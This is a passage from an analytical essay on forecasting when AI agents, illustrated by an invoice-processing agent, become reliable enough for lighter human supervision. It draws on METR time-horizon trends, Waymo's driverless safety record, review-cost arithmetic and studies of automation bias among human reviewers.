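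Both distributions have a longer tail on the late side, partly because the formula divides by the trend. A trend 40 percent faster than expected brings the crossing forward by one year, while one 40 percent slower delays it by 2.4 years. Ceilings add to the skew because they can only delay the crossing. In some simulated runs, the trend may be close to zero or the ceiling may be below 97 percent, so the agent never reaches the threshold. An average date is then meaningless, and the forecaster should give the median and the share of runs that never cross.

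Sampling the starting rate and the trend separately makes the range of projected dates too narrow. A lucky score for the newest model raises the estimates of both AI's current reliability and how fast it is improving, and both errors make the projected date too early. It is safer to resample the test results and refit the whole trend each time.

### Has the trend sped up?

All of this assumes that the trend stays constant. METR's time horizons show how much a forecast depends on which years the forecaster uses to estimate that trend. At the start of 2026, the longest horizon at 50 percent success was about five hours. Cotra calculates that it would reach about 16 hours by the end of the year if it doubled every 212 days, the rate for 2019 to 2025. It would reach 43 hours if it doubled every 118 days, the original METR paper's estimate for the period since 2024, and 54 hours if it doubled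 about every 3.5 months, the pace of 2025 alone.

In January, Cotra forecast a horizon of 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. By March she considered this much too low and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by December. If recent models' 50 percent horizon is about a working week, as press reports of METR's November update suggest, the 118-day doubling time gave the closest forecast and her March guess was too high. She concluded that the trend over the previous year would have been a better guide than the trend over the previous seven.

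Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that three of its four metrics had also accelerated relative to a straight line through the data since 2023. It compared several curves by how well they predicted results left out of the fit. The best fit used separate lines for models that reason before answering and models that don't, with the reasoning models improving two to three times as fast. But several other accelerating curves did nearly as well on any single metric, so Epoch AI couldn't settle on a precise growth rate.

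The 80 percent horizon has not always grown as fast as the 50 percent horizon. METR estimated that GPT-5.2, from December 2025, had a 50 percent horizon of 6 hours 34 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of 55 minutes. For Claude Opus 4.6, two months later, the estimates were about 12 hours and 70 minutes, so the 50 percent horizon had grown by 82 percent and the 80 percent horizon by only 27 percent. If Opus 4.6's slope was 0.59 rather than the 0.87 used earlier, its 97 percent horizon was 2.7 doublings further below its 50 percent horizon, which is 11 to 19 months of progress at METR's pace.

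Much of that gap probably came from the way METR fits its curves, and it didn't last. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the 80 percent horizon had reached three hours by April. Metavert cites a May risk report in which METR described the 50 and 80 percent trends as very similar. A forecaster who extended the two lines separately in February would have drawn the wrong conclusion about reliability.

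The most striking evidence of acceleration is the doubled pace at Anthropic mentioned earlier, from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on unreleased models. Their estimate applies only to well-specified tasks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

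Different choices in the analysis move this estimate between 1.1 and 2.9. On the illustrative trend, the agent would reach 97 percent after 3.2 years with an estimate of 1.1, and after 1.2 years with 2.9. Including models from all developers gives an estimate of 1.4, which would put the agent at 97 percent after 2.5 years. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

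Outsiders can't settle whether progress jumped once or its rate doubled, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mowshowitz grants that the public models alone could be read as a single jump at Claude Mythos, with no change in the trend before or after, but he thinks the data on internal models rule this out. A single jump worth a year of progress would bring every crossing date forward by one year. Doubling the rate would save 1.8 years on the way from 90 to 97 percent, and 4.3 years from 60 to 97 percent.

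### Why progress could slow down

Mertens and colleagues cited the cost of computing power and the physical limits of chips as reasons to treat their projection as an upper bound. AI companies have increased the computing power used for training three- to fourfold a year. Keeping that up beyond 2030 would probably cost trillions of dollars.

Reinforcement learning may run into limits sooner. It has driven much of the recent progress on checkable tasks, and companies could expand it very quickly while it used only a small part of their computing power. Once it uses a large part, it can grow only about as fast as the total. On this argument, doubling times of three or four months are temporary and should lengthen again towards seven.

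METR's findings at Anthropic count against an early slowdown. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power didn't cause the acceleration, and tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80 percent of it. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

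However, that pace may be hard to sustain. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that doubling overall progress today requires researchers' labour to have sped up around tenfold. Computing power for training hasn't grown any faster, so algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast as before. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, so in a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, their labour must have sped up by the square of that, or four- to ninefold. Each improvement also takes more work to find than the last, which raises the estimate further and means the speed-up must keep growing to maintain the new pace.

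If AI's help to researchers stops growing, the trend will slow. If that help grows faster than ideas become harder to find, the acceleration will compound, and any date based on a steady trend will be much too late. Cotra takes the second possibility very seriously.

Suppose the invoice agent improves at 0.36 logits a year for one more year, and then the rate either doubles or halves. Going from 90 to 97 percent would take 2.3 years in total if the rate doubles and 6.1 years if it halves. The effect of a slowdown also depends on when it comes. At METR's pace, an agent that is at 90 percent now could reach 97 before any of these limits apply. On the MIT trend, 1.5-hour tasks don't reach 90 percent until late 2028, so most of their progress to 97 falls in the years when computing power may have become too expensive to expand.

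### How past forecasts did

Todd compared forecasts by several groups with 18 months of progress and found that nearly all were too cautious. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated AI the most. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd himself forecast that models would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. They reached 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026.

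Todd attributes his misses to two mistakes. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also failed to appreciate that on a logarithmic curve a rise from 2 to 4 percent is as large a step as one from 10 to 20.

The record is mixed, though. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the combined forecast of 421 participants in a 2025 survey was about right on benchmarks and too low on revenue. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes the participants as mostly junior people who expected powerful AI fairly soon. They were recruited largely through the organisers' posts and newsletter, so their success is weak evidence of how well forecasters do in general.

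The same forecast can get two different grades. AI Futures' *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that METR's 80 percent horizon had moved 1.04 times as fast as the central trajectory of the model behind the scenario, but 0.66 times as fast as the curve in the published graph. The two figures differ because the graph contained an error.

In August 2026, Cotra graded ten of her own forecasts on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. In January she had chosen an easier and a harder task in each of five areas, and had given AI an 80 percent chance of managing the easier one by the end of the year and a 20 percent chance of managing the harder one. She judged that milestones were arriving 30 to 50 percent faster than she had predicted. Mathematics was far ahead, with several systems earning perfect scores at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad.

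Progress in logistics was only roughly on schedule. The easier task was to organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests, including the invitations, food and cake. Cotra thought AI could handle each component but found no documented case of it doing them all. The harder task, organising a wedding with 100 guests, was clearly out of reach, and she expected weak reliability and judgement to cause serious problems at that scale. She also noted that she had chosen tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI.

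### Does that record apply to reliability?

Most of these forecasts concern the best score on a test or the length of task that an AI completes half the time. Both can improve a lot while an agent still fails too often for a company to rely on it. Among forecasts with a known result, the closest to a reliability forecast are those of the 80 percent horizon, the length of task that an AI completes 80 percent of the time. Most people on the panel that Todd joined expected it to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it did so eight months early. Todd predicted six hours, with a range of about five to nine, and in October he considered his forecast on track. This suggests that forecasters were too cautious about reliability as well, at least on software tasks that a program can score.

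Todd also forecast that FrontierMath scores would reach 97 percent in 2030, and in September they were three points short. They had risen from 40 to 94 percent in nine months, a gain of 3.2 in log-odds that would take nearly nine years on the illustrative trend. No single yearly trend can fit both that test and a waiter's three restaurant bills. FrontierMath counts how many different problems a model can solve, so a score of 97 percent wouldn't mean that the model gets 97 percent of ordinary work right.

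Outside such tests, forecasts have often erred in the other direction, by expecting progress too early. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five well-known predictions by August and marked four as missed, including those that AI would make radiologists obsolete and that agents would join the workforce in 2025. The site collects the most attention-grabbing claims, so a low success rate is unsurprising. But these two failures were about AI doing a job, which requires reliability, while the one success was a prediction that AI would win a gold medal in mathematics.

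Naam argues that benchmarks favour well-defined tasks because a machine has to be able to score them. If so, forecasts scored against benchmarks share that bias, and a forecaster who underestimated benchmark scores could still overestimate how well AI does real work, such as processing invoices. His figures for work inside OpenAI and Google suggest this, although they cover only a few months.

More direct evidence should come next year. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) forecasts that at least one agent will fail half as often at unfamiliar tasks after a month of working for customers, with no change to its underlying model. For an agent with 90 percent reliability, that would equal about two years of progress on the illustrative trend. A single agent would fulfill the prediction, so even a success would show only that such learning is possible.

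Vague definitions make these forecasts hard to score. In a separate post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra warns that for milestones a few years away, changing the definition can easily double or triple the median forecast. "The agent handles invoices reliably" could mean that a manager would accept 97 percent of them without edits or that an auditor would find nothing wrong with them, and the agent might meet those two standards years apart.

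### Combining the curves

A forecaster ends up with several curves that fit the past about equally well. To combine them, the forecaster can calculate, for each future year, the chance under each curve that the agent has crossed the threshold, and then take a weighted average of those chances. This works better than averaging the dates, because a curve with a ceiling may never reach the threshold. It also works better than averaging the trends, which hides the disagreement between the curves and is close to Todd's mistake of forecasting halfway between two paces.

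In this example, the trend of 0.36 gets a weight of one half, and trends twice as fast and half as fast get a quarter each. The errors in the starting rate and trend are the same as in the first simulation.

| Chance of having reached 97 percent | 2 years | 3 years | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow trend (0.18 a year) | 0% | 0% | 7% | 90% |
| Middle trend (0.36 a year) | 1% | 24% | 90% | almost 100% |
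| Fast trend (0.72 a year) | 68% | 97% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| Weighted average | 17% | 36% | 72% | 98% |

The median is still 3.6 years, but the middle 80 percent of dates now run from 1.7 to 7.6 years, compared with 2.6 to 5.0 for the middle trend alone. A possible ceiling would extend the late end further.

The weight given to each curve should depend partly on how well it would have predicted recent models' success rates from those of older models. This test isn't enough on its own, because most of its data come from success rates well below 97 percent. A curve can predict very accurately between 50 and 80 percent and still miss a ceiling at 96. The best way to estimate the ceiling is to inspect a sample of failures and count how many no agent could have avoided.

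When a forecaster has a fast and a slow trend for the same invoices, at most one is right, so the forecaster weights them by how likely each is. Both trends can be right if they describe different kinds of work, such as a fast one for matching purchase orders and a slow one for disputed deliveries. The forecaster then projects each type separately and adds up the failures, as in the earlier example with two kinds of invoice.

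The company can also revise the weights as new results come in. After one year, the agent would be at 91.5 percent on the slow trend, 92.8 on the middle one and 94.9 on the fast one. A test of 1,000 new invoices has a margin of error of about 1.6 points at those rates. If the company knows today's rate well, that test is enough to tell the fast trend from the other two, but telling the slow trend from the middle one would take several thousand invoices or another year.

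## What does the record of driverless cars say about the last few percent?

Forecasts for AI agents rest on a few years of data, but self-driving vehicles have a much longer record. Engineers at Carnegie Mellon University had a truck driving itself on roads in 1986, and Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving project, has run a public taxi service without drivers since 2020. Driving is the best-documented case of people giving up moment-to-moment supervision as a machine became more reliable.

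### Does each nine take longer?

In an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, described progress as a "march of nines". A system that works 90 percent of the time has one nine, 99 percent is two, and 99.9 percent is three. Karpathy said that each further nine takes the same amount of work, and that a good demo achieves only the first.

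This may sound like a prediction that progress will slow down, but it doesn't imply that. If a team does the same amount of work every year, each nine takes the same time, T years:

failure rate after t years = starting failure rate × 10^(−t / T)

That is the same steady decline as a constant halving time, and only the gains in percentage points shrink.

Karpathy recalled getting through two or three nines in about five years at Tesla. At that pace, each nine (a tenfold cut in failures) takes 20 to 30 months, and failures halve every six to nine months. Going from 90 to 97 percent is about half a nine and would take 10 to 16 months. That is within the range implied by METR's time horizons and much faster than the MIT trend. But Karpathy was guessing at the number of nines, and he gave no data showing that each took equal work.

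Reliability engineers often assume something less convenient. Perrone (2024), in *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines*, uses a power law in which failures fall as the cars accumulate miles:

failure rate = a × (miles driven)^(−β)

Each nine then takes 10^(1/β) times as many miles as the cars have already driven, which is 100 times as many if β is 0.5 and more than 2,000 times if it is 0.3. Perrone, who runs a robotics company, gives an example in which matching human drivers' death rate takes 4 trillion miles if β is 0.5 and a billion trillion if it is 0.3. The example's starting failure rate is only illustrative, and it looks far too high. At Waymo's current mileage, even the more favourable β of 0.5 gives more than one death per million miles, about a hundred times Waymo's actual rate of crashes with serious injury or death.

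A failure rate that follows a power law in miles driven can still fall exponentially over time if the fleet grows fast enough. Waymo's cumulative driverless mileage grew from one million in January 2023 to 271 million in June 2026. At that average growth rate, mileage increases a hundredfold in just under three years. If Waymo stopped growing and kept driving about four million miles a week, the next hundredfold increase would take 130 years.

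An invoice agent that learns from its mistakes could face a small version of this problem, because its failures become rarer as it improves. If it handles 1,000 invoices a day, the company collects 1,000 failures in ten days at 90 percent reliability, but needs about 33 days at 97 percent.

### Counting takeovers

While a car has a safety driver, developers can count takeovers, in which control passes from the car to the driver. The car may hand over control because it has detected a fault or a danger, or the driver may step in unprompted. Takeovers are much more common than serious crashes, so developers can see a trend in them much sooner. The number of takeovers per mile has fallen as companies have driven more.

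Researchers at Heriot-Watt University and City, University of London fitted such trends to 51 months of Waymo's takeovers in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020). They found the trends useful for planning road tests, but say that extending them can't support a claim that a car is safe.

How often drivers take over from the car is a poor measure of danger. They sometimes take over because the ride is uncomfortable or because they don't trust the car in unfamiliar traffic, and they overlook some dangers that happen to end well. As the car improves, drivers trust it more and watch the road less, so takeovers can fall partly because drivers have become worse at noticing problems. A company that regulators judge by its takeovers also has an incentive to reduce takeovers instead of danger.

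A falling failure rate doesn't mean that every software update is an improvement. Safety depends on the version now on the road, but the trend comes from earlier versions. If the latest update made the car worse, the forecast would stay the same until the failures began.

Both problems would affect a company that tracked how often its clerks corrected the invoice agent. Corrections might fall because the agent had improved or because the clerks had stopped reading, as many Claude Code users apparently had. The company could find out which by planting a few invoices with known errors and counting how many the clerks catch.

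### How many miles would prove it?

Crashes are a more direct measure, but the worst ones are very rare. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to demonstrate that they are safe. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95 percent confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a company would need 275 million miles without a death. The same calculation gave the figure of 99 flawless invoices for an agent at 97 percent.

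A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover about 275 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20 percent would require observing 96 deaths, which would take the same fleet 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years. At the time, Google's cars had driven 1.3 million miles, with trained operators on board. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove the cars safe by test-driving alone before selling them.

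Their calculation leaves out anything a developer knows before the cars reach the road, such as results from simulations or checks on a simple backup system that can stop the car. Bayesian statistics can include such knowledge, but it normally requires a probability for every possible failure rate, which nobody can justify. Zhao and colleagues' conservative Bayesian method needs much less. A developer might state only that it is 90 percent confident that its car is at least 100 times safer than human drivers. Many sets of probabilities fit that statement, and the method uses the set that gives the least favourable answer.

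If nobody has died, the least favourable case is a 90 percent chance that the car only just meets the goal and a 10 percent chance that it is very slightly worse than a human driver, since such a car is the hardest to tell from a safe one. Driving without a death then raises the odds:

odds that the car is safe enough = prior odds × e^((p − g) × miles)

Here p is the death rate of human drivers per mile and g is the rate the developer is aiming for. A developer that starts out 90 percent confident (odds of 9 to 1) needs 69 million miles to reach 95 percent confidence (19 to 1). One that starts out only 10 percent confident needs 476 million, far more than in Kalra and Paddock's calculation.

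The same method works for invoices. Suppose the company wants to show that its agent is at least 97 percent reliable, and its prior belief is that the agent reaches 99 percent:

| Prior confidence that the system meets its goal | Miles without a death, to match human drivers | Invoices without an error, to show 97 percent |
|---|---|---|
| None used (Kalra and Paddock's method) | 275 million | 99 |
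| 90 percent | 69 million | 37 |
| 10 percent | 476 million | 252 |

The strong prior greatly reduces the testing a company needs, but only if the company can justify it. An update can also undo much of that reduction. Suppose a developer's cars have driven 69 million miles without a death, and the developer then releases a new version. If it is 99 percent sure the new version is no worse, it needs another 19 million miles to make the same claim. If it is 80 percent sure, it needs about 170 million, more than the first version did, because its confidence in the original design no longer carries over directly.

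### When the safety drivers left

Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, without waiting for a statistical proof. By August of that year it had driven a little over 20 million autonomous miles on public roads, less than a tenth of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, plus more than 10 billion in simulation. San Francisco followed in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and, on a limited scale, Austin in 2024. Waymo completed its first million miles with nobody behind the wheel in January 2023, according to its *First Million Rider-Only Miles* (2023). Passengers in California could ride on freeways from November 2025.

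For each release, Waymo relies on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by test results, that the remaining risk is acceptable. After the release, it checks that judgement against crash statistics. Supervision therefore ended at different times in different cities and on different kinds of road, depending on how much indirect evidence the company considered sufficient.

People still help driverless cars, in an arrangement that resembles supervised autonomy. In a confusing or unusual situation, a car can contact a remote assistant for more information. Waymo says this was part of the design from the beginning and credits it with helping the service grow safely. Karpathy is less impressed and says companies have moved the people "to somewhere where you can't see them", though he admits he doesn't know how Waymo's system works.

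Early forecasts were too optimistic. Karpathy had a perfect ride in a Waymo demo around 2014 and thought the technology was very close, but the public service was still six years away and opened in only one city. By 2022, aggressive predictions had repeatedly disappointed, and Google's project still wasn't operating at large scale after 13 years, according to *Humans are very reliable agents* (alyssavance, 2022). Progress then became much faster, and by November 2026 Waymo was operating in 15 cities (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). A forecaster who had extrapolated from the first 13 years would have missed this. Cars that can drive anywhere, in all conditions, still don't exist, so forecasts of full autonomy remain either wrong or unsettled.

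### Fewer crashes, but no freeways

In 271 million driverless miles through June 2026, Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. Waymo estimates that human drivers in the same areas would have had 3.77, which makes its rate 82 percent lower. Its rate of crashes with serious injuries or deaths was 95 percent lower than the estimate for human drivers.

These are the company's own figures, but independent researchers found something similar. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and finds 81 percent fewer injury crashes than for human drivers. For all crashes serious enough to report to the police, Waymo's rate was 1.28 per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, according to Smart Cities Dive. Its rate for these crashes was 76 percent lower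 than that of human drivers in Phoenix and 35 percent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was slightly higher, though Waymo drove few miles there.

It is harder to tell whether the cars are still getting safer. After about 22 million miles, Waymo had 73 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers, according to Highways News' *Waymo publishes data suggesting its robotaxis are almost four times safer*. The reduction had risen to 82 percent at 170 million miles and was the same at 220 million (Waymo, 2026) and 271 million.

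These are averages over all miles so far, so they respond slowly to improvements. Even so, for the average to stay at 82 percent, the reduction over the last 100 million miles must have been roughly 80 to 84 percent. If the crash rate had halved, the reduction over those miles would have been about 91 percent. On this measure, Waymo's crash rate hasn't recently fallen by anything close to the factor of ten needed to gain a nine.

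Part of the reason may be that Waymo can't prevent many of the remaining crashes. Just over half of the injury crashes that it sorts by type are front-to-rear collisions. In the IIHS data, Waymo's cars hit the vehicle ahead 91 percent less often than human-driven cars did, but were hit from behind only 40 percent less often. Other people's driving limits what better software can achieve, as unreadable scans do for the invoice agent.

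Waymo also says it has too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths, although it must have passed Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million miles in July 2026. They assume that nobody dies and that the car never changes, and they use the national death rate for all roads. Waymo compares its cars with local drivers on surface streets and combines data from many versions of its software.

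The crash figures exclude freeways, where Waymo's cars had problems. On November 5, 2026, three of them drove into an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. In another incident, a Waymo tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reports that nobody was hurt and no car collided with anything. On November 11, California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety", and Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets. Its service on surface streets continued, with more than half a million rides a week.

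Similar incidents had led Waymo to pause freeway rides in May. It made changes and began to bring the rides back in late July, but cars kept entering construction zones. Zhao and colleagues had warned about this kind of problem. A good record with earlier software and on other roads did not show that the updated cars would be safe on freeways. Three cars running the same software also made the same mistake at the same place, whereas three human drivers would probably not all have made it.

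Waymo has put specialists back behind the wheel for its freeway tests, while the rest of its driving has stayed driverless. Even for this one company, a single date for the end of supervision would be inaccurate.

### How similar is office work?

Waymo's reliability is far above 97 percent. At about eight miles per ride, its injury crash rate comes to one in every 190,000 rides, so more than 99.999 percent of rides have no injury crash. At 97 percent, half a million weekly rides would include 15,000 failures. Even the current rate may not satisfy the public. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that robotaxis would need to be "magnitudes safer" than human drivers to expand.

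Office work rarely needs to be as reliable as driving, because most mistakes do less harm and someone can undo them. The lower target is also much easier to test. An agent can process 99 invoices in a morning, while Waymo took years to drive 275 million miles. But the acceptable failure rate depends on how much harm a failure does, and some office mistakes are severe. Karpathy thinks serious software has the same problem as driving, since one error can leak the personal data of millions of people.

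Patel pointed out in the interview that agents also make rare mistakes sooner because they work so fast. A clerk would need about 31 working days to process the 1,000 invoices the company handles each day. If the agent were exactly as careful as a clerk who makes a given blunder once in seven years, it would make that blunder about every 56 working days.

Driving differs more clearly from office work in how much time a supervisor has to react. A driver can correct most small errors with the next turn of the wheel, as a commenter on *Humans are very reliable agents* noted, but some errors leave only seconds to respond. IIHS warns that supervising a partly automated car is monotonous, that attention fades, and that many drivers trust the system too much. Cars that drive themselves but need a person ready to take over on request are very rare. A clerk checking a finished invoice can take several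 minutes and look up the purchase order, so supervised autonomy should be easier to arrange in an office than in a car.

It is less clear whether agents will need as many years as cars did. Patel objected that much of the decade went into teaching cars to see and to handle unfamiliar situations, which today's general models can already do to some extent. Moving an agent to a new kind of work might then be like taking a driverless car to a new city. Karpathy wasn't convinced, because the models still have many gaps. The construction closures partly support him, since driverless cars failed repeatedly on a few miles of a different kind of road after driving hundreds of millions of miles elsewhere.

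Office work is also much more varied than driving, and companies measure it less. Although US regulators require companies to report crashes of automated vehicles, IIHS had to remove hundreds of duplicate records and could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, the one company that discloses its driverless mileage. Nobody collects comparable figures on wrongly paid invoices. California took Waymo's driverless cars off its freeways six days after the Burlingame incident, but no regulator monitors invoice agents. A company using one would have to notice a pattern of errors itself and return the affected invoices to its clerks.

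## At what success rate does lighter supervision make sense?

A clerk who checks invoices costs money whether or not there is anything to find, so the invoice company should compare the cost of a check with the losses it prevents. Let p be the agent's success rate, c the cost of reviewing one result, and d the share of errors that a reviewer catches. L is the loss from an error that gets through, beyond what it would have cost to fix in time. An average review prevents a loss of (1 − p) × d × L. Reviewing every result pays when that is more than c, or:

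L / c > 1 / ((1 − p) × d)

If reviewers catch 70 percent of errors and the agent succeeds on 90 percent of tasks, review is worthwhile only when an uncaught error costs at least about 14 times as much as a review. That ratio rises to about 48 at a 97 percent success rate and 143 at 99 percent. False alarms would raise these ratios, because clerks spend time on them too.

### Cheap errors and costly ones

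Suppose a clerk costs $40 an hour and takes three minutes per review. Then c is $2, and reviewing all 1,000 invoices costs $2,000 a day. At a 90 percent success rate, the reviews are justified only if each error costs at least $29. At 97 percent, that threshold rises to $95.

If the agent's only mistake is to choose the wrong budget code, and the accountants need $20 worth of time to sort out each one later, the reviews don't pay at either rate. If its only mistake is to pay the wrong supplier, at an average loss of $400, they pay at both. The success rate at which the company should stop is:

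break-even success rate = 1 − c / (d × L)

Lighter supervision starts to make sense at a success rate of 85.7 percent when an error costs $20, 95.2 percent when it costs $60, and 99.3 percent when it costs $400. Moving from 90 to 97 percent changes the decision only for errors that cost between $29 and $95.

Most agents will make both kinds of mistake. If one error in 20 costs $400 and the others cost $20, the average error costs $39 and the break-even rate is 92.7 percent. At 97 percent the company would stop its full reviews, and it would then pay the wrong supplier once or twice a day. But it could still have a clerk compare only the supplier's name and bank account. This might take 15 seconds per invoice and cost $167 a day in total, and at the same 70 percent catch rate it would prevent about one $400 error a day.

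### Checking only some of the invoices

Reviewing a random half of the invoices halves both the cost and the benefit, so it does not change the break-even point. Random samples are useful for checking whether the agent still performs as well as the company thinks. Fifty reviews a day cost $100. In a five-day week, the clerks would find about five errors if the agent is still at 97 percent, and 17 or 18 if it has slipped back to 90.

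Sending only doubtful invoices to a clerk changes the break-even point, because the rule then applies separately to the doubtful invoices and the rest. Suppose an agent at 97 percent marks 100 of the day's 1,000 invoices as doubtful, and these contain 18 of its 30 errors. Its success rate is 82 percent on the doubtful invoices and 98.7 percent on the other 900. Review is justified for the doubtful invoices if an error costs at least $16, but for the others only if an error costs at least $214.

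Daily gain or loss from reviews, after paying the clerks:

| Cost of an uncaught error | Review all, agent at 90% | Review all, agent at 97% | Review 100 doubtful invoices, agent at 97% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | −$600 | −$1,580 | +$52 |
| $60 | +$2,200 | −$740 | +$556 |
| $400 | +$26,000 | +$6,400 | +$4,840 |

With good routing, reviewing the marked invoices is worthwhile even if each error costs only $20. If each error costs $400, the company should still review every invoice, because the 900 unmarked ones contain 12 errors.

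### Why people miss rare errors

So far d has stayed at 70 percent, but people tend to catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare. At three minutes per review, a clerk comes across an error every 30 minutes on average if the agent succeeds 90 percent of the time, and every 100 minutes if it succeeds 97 percent of the time. In Norman Mackworth's experiments of 1948 to 1950, people watched a dial for occasional irregular movements, and their detection rate fell steeply within the first half hour.

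Trust in a machine makes this worse, an effect psychologists call automation bias. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026) describes a 1999 flight-simulator study by Skitka and colleagues. When an automated aid failed to warn of a problem, people using the aid missed 41 percent of such events, compared with 3 percent for people without it. The essay also cites Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, which points out that people who supervise a system that rarely fails get little practice at dealing with failures.

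Anthropic measured how often people refuse dangerous commands before it changed the default in Claude Code. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

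Anthropic's automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands. The testers caught only six of the 116 that it would have let through, so adding a person to the automatic check would have raised the share caught from 89.0 to 89.6 percent.

These testers were not working on their own code and had nothing at stake, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. Those who got through 50 requests may also have been the quickest to click. A clerk who spends three minutes with the purchase order should do better than someone who glances at a command. The 13.6 percent is therefore a poor estimate of d for invoices, but it shows how low d can be.

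| Agent's success rate | Share of errors clerks catch | Wrong invoices that get through each day | Break-even ratio of L to c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 70% | 30 | 14 |
| 95% | 30% | 35 | 67 |
| 97% | 70% | 9 | 48 |
| 97% | 13.6% | 26 | 245 |
| 97% | 5% | 28.5 | 667 |

If clerks stay as alert as before, raising the success rate from 90 to 97 percent cuts the errors that reach suppliers from 30 to 9. If their catch rate drops to that of Anthropic's testers, the errors fall only to 26. Before the success rate reaches 97 percent, more errors could reach suppliers than at 90 percent, as in the second row.

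The break-even ratio also rises as the catch rate, d, falls. At a catch rate of 13.6 percent, reviewing every invoice no longer saves money, even when an error costs $400. The company would be right to stop those reviews, but only because they catch too few errors. The agent would still make $12,000 worth of mistakes a day, so the company would need a better check or a narrower job for the agent.

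Planting errors could help. Adding 70 faulty invoices a day to the 30 that the agent gets wrong would give clerks about as many errors to find as they had at a 90 percent success rate, for an extra $140 a day in reviews. If the catch rate fell only because errors became rarer, this would restore it to 70 percent and stop about 17 more real errors a day.

### Are reviewers of AI code becoming less careful?

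Evidence from ordinary work is harder to interpret. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 11,429 reviews of code changes by AI agents in public software projects, made over seven months by 400 people who each reviewed at least ten changes. The share of reviews that approved the changes rose from 30.1 percent in the earlier half of each reviewer's period to 36.8 percent in the later half. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, approvals rose from 27.9 to 42.4 percent, while comments on specific lines of code fell by 22 percent.

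The changes had not become smaller. Approvals of human-written changes in the same projects fell during those months, so the reviewers hadn't become more lenient in general. Reviewers who approved more also tended to comment less. Yu and colleagues think habit under a growing workload is the most likely explanation, but they had no measure of code quality. The agents all received updates in 2025, so better code could also explain the increase in approvals and the drop in comments.

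The approval rate in Claude Code is ambiguous in the same way. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* gives an earlier figure of 93 percent, compared with 97 percent in August 2026. Yet users still reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work. Plans come up less often than commands and are easier to judge, though users may also reject a plan because they have changed their minds about what they want.

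### Twelve measures of reliability

Routing works only if something can distinguish the doubtful invoices from the rest. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures that ability separately from the success rate, as one of twelve properties. Its four groups of measures come from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures can kill people.

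| Group | Measure | What it would mean for the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Repeated attempts at one invoice all succeed or all fail |
| | Action types | The agent uses the same mix of actions each time |
| | Action order | It takes them in the same order |
| | Resources | It uses similar amounts of time and money |
| Robustness | Faults | It succeeds as often when a tool times out or returns an error |
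| | Environment | It succeeds as often when a database changes its date format |
| | Instructions | It succeeds as often when someone rewords the request |
| Predictability | Calibration | It is right on 80 percent of the invoices where it reports 80 percent confidence |
| | Discrimination | It reports more confidence on invoices it got right than on those it got wrong |
| | Brier score | Its confidence is close to the actual result, measured by the average squared gap |
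| Safety | Compliance | It rarely breaks the company's rules |
| | Harm severity | The violations that do occur have minor consequences |

Outcome consistency is the average over tasks of (2s − 1)², where s is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. Over many attempts at each invoice, an agent with a 90 percent chance of getting any invoice right scores 0.64, and one with a 97 percent chance scores 0.88. An agent that always gets the same 90 percent of invoices right and the rest wrong scores 1.

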